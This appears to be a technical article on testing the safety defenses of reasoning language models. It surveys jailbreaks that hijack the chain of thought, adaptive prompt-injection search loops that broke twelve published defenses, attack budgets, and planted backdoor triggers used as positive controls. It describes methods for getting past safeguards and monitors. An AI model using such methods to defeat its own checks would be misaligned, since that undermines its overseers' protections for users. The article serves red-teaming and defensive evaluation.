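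Results for one model don't carry over to another. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models in which measured faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

### Labeling the reasoning and the answer separately

Most safety benchmarks score only the final answer, so they can't identify follow-through failures or harmful reasoning that precedes a safe answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, scored both the reasoning and the answer and counted how often they disagreed. On StrongREJECT, they disagreed in none of gpt-oss-20b's responses and in 26% of the responses from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. An attack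 on the start of the reasoning raised the disagreement rate in nine of ten comparisons. In one model, the rate rose from 6% to 37% while 97% of the answers remained safe, so a test of answers alone would have missed nearly all of the attack's effect.

Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch "deceptive", but a mismatch is not evidence of an intention to deceive. Their rate also combines two very different failures. Safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer is a follow-through failure and directly helps an attacker, while harmful reasoning followed by a refusal matters mainly if someone can read the reasoning. And a model that reasons harmfully and answers harmfully every time would have a perfect disagreement rate of zero. Testers should report all four combinations:

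| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | The defense worked | Follow-through failed |
| Harmful reasoning | The answer was safe despite the reasoning | An earlier step failed |

The labels are often wrong. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well automatic safety classifiers judge each part of an exchange. It contains 5,000 sets of a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer, in English and Chinese. Three language models labeled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote and quoted the text that supported their decision. People reviewed the cases that had no valid quotation. About 46% of the chains of thought and 45% of the answers were unsafe. Half of the models that wrote them had been edited to stop refusing, so these shares don't measure how often ordinary models fail.

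Wu and colleagues then tested 18 classifiers and scored each with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100. The average was 75.75 for prompts, 70.53 for answers and 66.31 for reasoning. Reasoning is probably harder to judge because it mixes safe and unsafe content and may discuss a danger to reject it.

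Errors of this size can create false mismatches. The classifier that did best on reasoning wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe chains of thought and 14.8% of safe answers. If every chain and answer in a test were safe, and its errors on the two were independent, it would still report a mismatch in about 26% of cases. The real figure would probably be lower because the errors overlap, and Zhou and colleagues could not have found a rate of zero for gpt-oss-20b if their own labels had been this noisy on clear refusals. Even so, a tester should have people check a sample of the labels before treating a mismatch rate as a property of the model.

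Finer labels are even less reliable. The best automatic classifier that Kakkar and colleagues trained for their 16 types reached an F1 of only 0.64 out of 1. For a few dozen successful attacks, it's better to have people read the reasoning and identify the first failed step.

### Attacks aimed at the reasoning

Several published attacks target particular steps. H-CoT (Kuo and colleagues, 2025) targets the application step, and it reduced refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) weakened the noticing step in four 2025 models and succeeded on 94% to 100% of harmful requests. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) stopped models from doing their own safety reasoning, so that noticing failed. Attack success rose from 0% to 95% on a model trained with TARS and from 0% to 98%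 on SafeChain, a model trained to imitate safety reasoning. HauntAttack, which also targets noticing, still worked on RealSafe-R1, an open model trained on safety reasoning, although an older attack's success rate there had fallen to zero.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and re-tests give a mixed picture. Zhao and colleagues ran H-CoT again on the models they had attacked themselves, using 100 requests:

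| Model | H-CoT, re-run | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% | 94% |

Claude 4 Sonnet would have seemed fairly robust to anyone who tested it only with H-CoT. Low success rates for a re-run attack are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues measured rates of about 5% to 21% for H-CoT on gpt-oss-20b, but they had to recreate part of the attack because its published code was incomplete. The rates may be low because the model resisted the attack or because the copy was weaker than the original.

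Newer models did somewhat better. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded on 68% to 76% of 50 requests against GPT-5-mini, depending on the reasoning effort. That is a difference of only four requests, so this test shows no clear benefit from more effort. Chen and colleagues tried two of their four attacks on three closed models and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Scores ranged from 14 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 42 for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with about 72 for gpt-oss-20b under their strongest attack on the same requests. They lacked the access needed for the other two attacks, and Anthropic has since released newer models than Opus 4.8. The trend is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues had designed these attacks for older models.

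The original tests can be accurate and still miss this weakness. A 98% refusal rate for plainly worded requests is almost no evidence of how a model handles requests designed to disrupt its reasoning. The 0% figures for TARS and SafeChain also come from plain requests. TARS's original tests included stronger attacks too, but none aimed at the answer that follows the reasoning. The gap is clearest for RealSafe-R1, where the older attack measured resistance to a known technique and HauntAttack measured something else.

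Chen and colleagues copied the internal states from the reasoning stage of a refusal into a gpt-oss-20b run that was about to comply, and the outcome changed to a refusal for all 50 prompts. Follow-through in this model is evidently strong, as the defense requires. But strong follow-through is also a weakness, because an attacker who gains control of the reasoning largely controls the answer. A developer who strengthens follow-through should therefore also train the model to check its final answer independently, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

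### How much the training helps

Safety reasoning may still be useful despite these failures. In April 2026, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* compared ordinary models with copies trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning. It tested them with a general-purpose attack in which a second language model revises its request after each reply, for up to eight rounds.

| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
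|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 88% | 68% |

The drop from 68% to 18% is large, and it held against an attack that could respond to the model's replies. The smaller model gained much less, possibly because of its size, but the two models also came from different developers and learned from different teachers. The copies were also trained on thousands of additional safety examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the extra refusals.

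The attack was adaptive only in a limited sense, because its design did not account for the model's reasoning about rules. The 18% is therefore a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve, and the results for TARS and SafeChain suggest the true figure could be much higher.

In the same study, researchers generated eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe responses still contained reasoning, but they were closer than the safe ones to the model's output before safety training. The trained models evidently could reach the right answer, but not reliably, which suggests that the remaining failures come more from faulty application or follow-through than from missing knowledge. An attacker can exploit this by asking again, so testers should log several responses per request.

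The researchers tried to use it for defense by generating eight responses and choosing the one least like the original model's output. On three standard benchmarks, this reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%. It made almost no difference against the adaptive attack. The success rate fell from 68% to 66% for the smaller model and stayed at 18% for the larger one.

A defense can also lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* examined several defenses meant to encourage deliberation and found that they mostly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, while signs of real deliberation became rarer. The April study measured general knowledge and mathematics but not needless refusals, so some of its gain may have come from them. A tester can check for this by using the four-step log on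 harmless requests that sound alarming. If the defense works, the log should show that the model noticed the possible danger, recalled the rule, concluded that it didn't apply, and helped.

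## Searching for attacks that fit the defense

Researchers who had studied how such models reason wrote the attacks that broke TARS, SafeChain and RealSafe-R1. Nobody has had time to write attacks like that for a brand-new defense, so its tester can either reuse attacks designed for older systems or search for new ones that fit this defense. Reusing old attacks takes much less work, but it often gives success rates near zero when a proper search would find attacks that succeed much more often.

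### Known attacks and default settings

A defense may do well on a published list of jailbreaks only because its designers trained it on similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that flag harmful requests so that a system can block them. About 1,300 of the test prompts came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145, most of them harmful requests in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts, but its accuracy dropped less, to 49.7% on the new ones, which was higher than Qwen3Guard's.

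The public set included about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, which widens the gap between the two scores of any model that rarely flags anything. This doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop because, judging by Young's figures, it also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. But the new prompts were subtler too, so, as Young acknowledges, the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorized the public ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points. Young didn't optimize them against any of the models, so an attacker who did would probably get even more past the guardrails.

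Instead of a list of attacks, many testers use an optimizer, a program that generates and refines attacks automatically. Most standard optimizers predate reasoning models. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which presents a safety training method for reasoning models, had to adapt the ones it used, for example by making one attack score only the final answer, not the reasoning. Changes like this let an attack run properly on a reasoning model, but they don't fit it to the defense.

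The choice of optimizer matters far more on some models than on others. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 published attacks on the same 200 harmful requests. The table shows five of these attacks, each allowed up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Four use a second language model to write the prompts, and the fifth, Best-of-N, varies the prompt at random. The figures are the share of requests for which an automatic classifier judged at least one call successful.

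| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model | The more resistant of two gpt-oss reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% |

All five attacks look equally strong against the ordinary model. Against the reasoning model, a tester who used only Rainbow Teaming would report perfect robustness, while one who used only ReNeLLM would report almost none.

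### Twelve defenses and one search loop

In October 2025, a team that included several researchers who had broken image-classifier defenses years earlier did the same to language-model defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They found that designers had mostly tested their defenses with fixed lists of attacks, or with generic optimizers on small budgets, and considered this a lower standard than image-classifier researchers had kept a decade before.

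They didn't invent a new kind of attack. They describe most existing ones as versions of a single loop:

1. Propose: generate some candidate attacks.
2. Score: run them against the defended system and rate how close each came to success.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to change how the next candidates are generated.

Scoring is the hardest step to get right. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, so a search that relies on it alone is little better than guessing. In one version of the loop, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate each candidate from 1 to 10. A search can also raise its score without succeeding. This happened in one of their experiments, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

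They used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they propose candidates.

Gradient methods need white-box access. They estimate how replacing each token would change the model's output, then try the most promising replacements. This works less well for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Gradient methods also take a lot of computation. One standard method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defense and generally recommend the other three families.

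The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model. In each session, it proposes an attack, receives the response and the score, and tries again, for five rounds in total. After 32 sessions on the same task, training makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of attack that worked better.

Guided search keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and prompts an attacker model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on some of them, without changing the model's weights. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

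The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded to their attacks, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

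| Type of defense | Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
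| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email. The attack got past Data Sentinel in every case, but the figure for that defense is not quite comparable with the others because it measures the model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

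Attackers who know how the MELON defense works succeed against it more often. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. Guided search got past it 76% of the time without a description of this method, by learning from what worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search the MELON paper and implementation details, the rate rose to 95%.

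People did even better than the programs. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while guided search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Attackers can now use much stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose candidates, so the gap has probably narrowed.

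Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any outside material, because planted instructions were bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. Such systems can only do a limited range of tasks, but because they weren't tested, the results don't show that every possible defense fails.

### From ordinary defenses to reasoning models

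None of the 12 defenses trained a model to reason about safety rules, so the lesson applies to reasoning-based defenses only by analogy. The analogy is a good reason not to trust low success rates from static attacks, which were misleading for all four types of defense. It is weaker evidence that reasoning-based defenses will fail just as badly. Their designers argue that a model that understands a rule can apply it to attacks it has never seen, unlike a model trained to recognize particular attacks.

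Some of the underlying models did reason, however. GPT-5 Mini, with no defense added, resisted AgentDojo's standard static attack every time, but guided search succeeded on 75% of the tasks, with a median of 58 queries per success. That was the lowest success rate under search for any undefended model, so its training may well have helped, but much less than the 0% from the static attack would suggest.

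In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) built a separate attacker for each of five open reasoning models. They compared two defenses that train a model to ignore text an attacker has added. Output training teaches the model to give the same reasoning and answer with or without the added text. Activation training teaches it to have the same internal states in both cases just before it starts reasoning.

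On gpt-oss-20b, output training worked better than activation training against static prompt injections. On one benchmark, 4.4% of attacks succeeded under output training, compared with 29.6% under activation training. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model against each defended model, and counted a task as broken if any of eight attempts worked. Output training did worse on this test, with 57.4% of tasks broken, compared with 37.0% under activation training. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the size of each increase is not very informative, but a developer who relied on the static test would have picked the defense that was weaker against trained attackers. Without either defense, the trained attackers broke all five models nearly every time.

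Another experiment, on jailbreaks, suggests why output training did worse. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that favored compliance, models with output training often followed it, while models with activation training usually still refused. Output training seems to have taught the models to pair safe answers with safe reasoning, which helps little once an attacker has changed the reasoning.

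### A defense that reasons about the user's task

The closest test of a reasoning-based defense under adaptive attack concerns prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues first re-tested seven existing defenses on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-4B. On average, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. For PIGuard, the rate rose from 5.7% to 50.0%, while for Prompt Sandwiching it rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%.

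Some of the rise may come from the choice of cases. The static rates cover 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all 420 was too expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases in which a simple static attack had already beaten the undefended model.

Their own defense, RETA, has the model reason before each action about whether anything it has just read is meant to divert it from the user's task, and whether the planned action follows from that task alone. The idea is that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. To train the model, He and colleagues first had an attacker model generate injections and rewarded it for approaches unlike earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the defended model for ignoring the injection, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly about both questions.

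They added the variety reward because, in an earlier attempt without it, the attacker settled on a couple of templates that worked, and the model learned to resist little else. The success rate of one type of attack missing from the model's training even rose, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The next table shows what the reasoning contributed on Qwen3-4B. The static column averages the results for five kinds of attack that the researchers kept out of training, and the other column gives the results of a guided search modeled on Nasr and colleagues' method.

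| Version of the model | Static attacks, 420 cases | Guided search, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Trained to imitate safe behavior | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| The same, with reasoning in the examples | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Adding reasoning to the examples cut the static success rate by almost four fifths, but the rate under guided search by less than a third. A static test alone would therefore have made the reasoning look much more effective than it was. The full method did much better under search, but it also changed how the model was trained, so the last row doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

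Across six adaptive attacks, RETA's average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, the best of the earlier defenses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.75% and 5.00%, a difference of three successes in 240 trials. RETA's worst result was 7.5% under guided search, or three of 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. A real attacker could also try all six attacks in turn. The separate results on Qwen3-4B imply that this would have broken three to seven of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%).

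These attacks adapted to the defended model's responses, but they were not very strong. Four of them had budgets of 80 to 260 queries per case, and the attacker models had at most 8 billion parameters. The smaller budget may not matter much for guided search, because Nasr and colleagues found that their guided search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The weaker attacker models probably matter more, because they generate the new approaches.

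He et al. say they assume an attacker who knows how the defense works. But in their guided search, the published briefing for the attacker model covers only what that model can observe, and doesn't mention that the target checks each action against the user's task. Against MELON, this kind of knowledge gave attackers a 19-point gain.

The results without any defense are another reason for doubt. The best adaptive attack broke only 57.5% of the 40 cases on the undefended Qwen3-4B, even though at least one of six simple static attacks had already succeeded on each case. Trying all six static attacks would have worked better than the adaptive attack. RETA's low attack success rates are encouraging, but they are only weak evidence that it would withstand a capable attacker.

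He and colleagues also read some of the successful attacks. In some of them, the model's reasoning correctly identified the planted instruction as untrustworthy, but the model carried it out anyway. The training had rewarded the reasoning and the final outcome separately, without checking that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

### How much search is enough

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit their attackers' computing power. *Fair ASR* argues against treating calls to the target model as unlimited, since companies cap messages and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

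Nasr and colleagues reply that they are asking whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defense can be secure because of the computation needed to break it, as encryption is, but only when that is more than anyone could obtain. They say a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't meet this standard.

Both positions are reasonable, since a developer may limit its claim to a fixed number of messages, as Larkfield did. But the dispute matters less in practice, because many of these defenses failed so quickly that a limit on messages would have stopped few of the attacks. When guided search succeeded on AgentDojo, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense. He, Wen and colleagues themselves built an attack from existing parts that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20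 calls.

A tester can avoid choosing a single budget by reporting a curve. For any budget B, *Fair ASR* defines the success rate as:

success at budget B = share of requests on which at least one of the first B calls succeeds

Plotting this for every B up to the limit shows how quickly an attack succeeds. The attack with the highest success rate can also change with B. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly found that some multi-turn attacks depended heavily on how much search they were allowed, while others did about as well with less.

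Counting only calls to the target can understate the attacker's effort. ReNeLLM needed very few of them, but it called its own attacker model many times to prepare each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a given area, if the attacker tries each candidate on a few requests before paying for a full test. A developer can more easily compare a dollar figure with what misuse is worth to an attacker, but the figure goes out of date as prices fall, so a tester should report the number of calls as well.

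An attack's success rate can level off for different reasons as the number of attempts grows. If it levels off near 100%, the attack has few goals left to achieve. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), doubling the budget from 10 to 20 attempts gained almost nothing on two models because the attack had already succeeded on 96% and 100% of its goals. If the rate levels off while still low, the defense may be strong, or the search may have stopped producing new kinds of attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared two kinds of search against the same defended model. Going from one query to 100 raised the success rate of one search from 4.7% to 67.0%, but raised the other's by only 3.0 points, leaving it near zero. A tester who ran only the second search could have mistaken its limits for a strong defense.

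A curve can also stay flat and then jump. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first. Partway through, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them until they beat the defense. Stopping early would have made Data Sentinel look robust.

One common way to set an attack budget is to check when attackers stop improving against undefended models. Shah and colleagues did this and gave every attacker the same training, about 19,200 attempts. Equal budgets make the comparison between defenses fair, but a defended model may take longer to break than an undefended one, so their success rates against the defended models could be too low. It would be safer to track the success rate against the defended model itself and continue until several separate runs, using more than one kind of search, have all stopped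 improving.

Suppose that Larkfield tests two versions of Heron-2 and counts how many of its 200 forbidden tasks an attacker can complete within a given number of messages per task:

| Version | 10 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Both versions meet the published claim of at most 10 tasks within 1,000 messages, and a single number would make them look identical. Version B is much better against casual users, who give up after a few messages. But its curve is still rising at 1,000 messages, so a slightly more patient attacker would probably exceed 10 tasks, and Larkfield should extend the test well beyond that point. Version A's curve has been flat since 100 messages, so continuing the same search is unlikely to reveal much, and Larkfield would learn more by trying a different kind of attack.

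## How to tell whether the attack used in a test was strong enough

A flat attack curve, like the one for version A of Heron-2, can come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and running the same attack for longer won't show which. A tester can learn more by running the attack on a system known to be vulnerable, as a positive control. Medical laboratories do the same when they include a sample known to contain the virus in each batch of tests. If that sample tests negative, they don't trust the other negatives.

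### The planted-weakness test

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built a positive control for image-classifier defenses. They argue that a critic should be able to reject a robustness test by showing that its attack was too weak, without having to break the defense. They compare this to rejecting a mathematical proof by finding an error in it, which doesn't require proving that the theorem is false.

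The early layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. The planted-weakness test keeps the early layers, including anything in them that spoils the attacker's gradient, and replaces only the last one. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

1. Make many copies of the image (usually 999) with random changes inside the allowed limit, and one copy with a change exactly at the limit.
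2. Run all the copies through the early layers and record their features.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "A" for the original image and the 999 copies, and "B" for the copy at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. It succeeds if it finds any allowed change that gives "B".
5. Try roughly as many random changes as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them gives "B".

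The copy at the limit is an adversarial example, so a strong enough attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. An attack that never reaches that point fails. The random search in step 5 measures how hard the test is. If random search succeeds almost as often as the attack, passing is weak evidence that the attack is strong. An attack that does no better than random search also fails.

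Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the team then broke the other two, guided by the failed tests. For one of the two, the original attack had found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Its code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the team fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

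The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the evaluators gave a working attack the classifier's own answers instead of the correct labels, so it sometimes corrected mistakes instead of causing them. The test missed this error because its new classifiers make no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test any harder. Four later attacks broke the defenses they targeted but still failed the test, probably because even stronger attacks exist.

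Some defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. To test an attack on such a defense, the tester plants an example that the detector accepts. But because the designers tuned the detector for a different classification task, it may reject almost nothing in the test's task, and an attack that ignores the detector could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which a sound attack must also pass. In this version, the attack must find an image that changes the classifier's answer and that the detector rejects.

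The second defense they broke had a detector, but the designers' own attack did not target it. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the detector and the rest of the defense scored 99% and cut the defense's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

Text attacks can also be tested on problems known to have solutions. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) searched up to a million short inputs at a time for ones that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a particular very unlikely token. They then ran two leading text attacks on the same problems. The better attack solved 11.1% of them and the other 3.1%. Even when the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The fact that these attacks had failed against safety-trained chatbots was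 therefore almost no evidence that the chatbots were robust. Text attacks are much stronger now, but a tester can still check them this way.

### How reasoning can spoil the attacker's signal

Most attacks on language models rely on feedback other than gradients, such as a score for each response. For these models, it makes sense to widen the idea of masking to cover anything in a defense that makes the attacker's feedback useless while the harmful inputs still exist. Sampled reasoning can do this in three ways, which resemble the three types of obfuscated gradient.

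| In an image classifier | In a reasoning model | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: an operation has no usable slope | The model picks each reasoning token from a list, so no slope connects the answer to the prompt | Search without gradients, or aim at a fixed piece of text |
| Stochastic gradients: the defense uses random choices | The same prompt produces different reasoning each time | Score many responses to each prompt and average them |
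| Vanishing gradients: the signal fades over a long computation | The answer comes after thousands of tokens, and early attempts all get the same refusal | Give partial credit, or practice on a weaker model first |

A gradient attack on text usually tries to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase. This gives the attack a gradient to follow, but the attacker has to choose where the phrase should go. Kim and colleagues put it at the start of TARS's reasoning because targeting the answer would have taken too much computation. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) describes an attack on reasoning models that took about six hours for a single case. It involved both the prompt and text the model generated later, so each step had to recompute everything in between. The estimates for attacks that worked across many prompts were 80 days for one version and more than 8,000 for another. A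 failed gradient attack may therefore show only that the attackers lacked the computing power to target the right part of the response.

Randomness in a model's responses hinders even attackers who never use gradients. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time and another 10% of the time. An attacker who sends each prompt once will see two refusals in about 86% of cases and learn nothing about which is better. With 200 responses to each, the better prompt gets more harmful answers about 96% of the time. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this randomness in its search by optimizing over the range of responses a model might give, which is close to averaging a gradient over many random draws.

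A strong defense can also prevent an attacker from learning during training. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, found that a beginning attacker rarely earned any reward against a strong defender, so its training stalled. Adding a warm-up stage fixed this. Without one, a tester might report a near-zero success rate that reflects the attacker's stalled training rather than the quality of the defense.

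The comparison with classifiers is limited because noisy responses also make a real attacker use more messages. If a claim includes a message limit, as Heron-2's does, noisy responses give some real protection, though less against an attacker who practices on a similar open-weight model.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Several warning signs for masked classifiers have counterparts in tests of reasoning models. Each is a reason to examine the attack more closely, but it can also appear when the attack is sound.

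Attackers who have a model's weights can also use any attack that only requires sending it messages. If they do clearly worse than attackers without the weights, that is a worrying sign that their attack was too weak. Equal results would be alarming in an image test, but they are a weak sign with text, where they may only mean that gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that a search using random changes and the model's output probabilities was as efficient as gradient-based attacks.

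Another sign of a weak attack is that more effort doesn't raise its success rate. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) examined the prompts that five attacks produced at each step. Only one attack consistently improved on its first prompt, and a second did so to a lesser extent. Much of these attacks' apparent progress may come from having more chances to get a harmful response. But an attack that doesn't improve isn't necessarily weak. On two of the models, one attack had little room to improve because its handwritten starting prompts already worked very well. And if the success rate stays near zero, the defense may be strong.

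Testers should also compare the optimizer with plain resampling, which means sending the same prompt repeatedly. If resampling does better, the optimizer may be following noise. A good optimizer can easily beat resampling. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues got harmful answers to 65% of requests by sampling 1,000 responses to each unaltered request, and to 84% by sampling only 50 responses to each optimized prompt.

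In the same experiments, one step of optimization took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as one response, so resampling can win on an equal computing budget even when the optimizer works. Comparing attacks on an equal number of queries can give a different result. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker that revised its attack after each response did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

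Finally, people may succeed where the program fails, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' contest. If the people kept to the threat model, their success proves that the program missed an attack that works. The program may still search well, since the people may have had more attempts.

Outperforming human attackers is only limited evidence that an automated attack is strong enough. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, by having it compete against a range of defending models. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

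### Controls that already exist

The simplest positive control is to run the attack on the same model without its defense. Shah and colleagues' trained attackers broke the undefended models nearly every time. This control rules out an attack that doesn't work at all, but it can't detect masking that the defense itself adds. For example, a plain gradient search breaks an undefended image classifier, but many defenses that used masking still stopped it.

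Older versions of the defended model are a better control because they had similar safety training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios. GPT-Red is therefore a capable attacker, but it had practiced on models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. GPT-5.6 may be much better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting an attacker with a different style.

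Researchers have also planted weaknesses in language models, though apparently not yet in one with a reasoning-based safety defense. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and gave each a secret trigger, a short string that made it comply with any such request. Twelve teams then searched for strings with this effect. An automatic grader gave more harmful answers lower safety scores.

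Their figures show why a control needs a random baseline:

| Model | No trigger | Random strings | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| Model 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |

Random strings barely affected model 2, so a team that substantially lowered that model's score must have searched well. On model 1, part of the drop could be due to luck.

The control separated strong searches from weak ones. Over all five models, the planted triggers brought the total score from 12.0 to −37.7. The best team reached −33.4, while three teams stayed above 9. However, the best two teams used a shortcut. Planting a trigger changed how the model represented the trigger's tokens, so these teams compared the five models' weights to find the tokens that had changed most. For four of the models, this let the winning team narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62.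 The shortcut does not help find weaknesses that nobody planted. On one model, though, the winning team used gradients instead and found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

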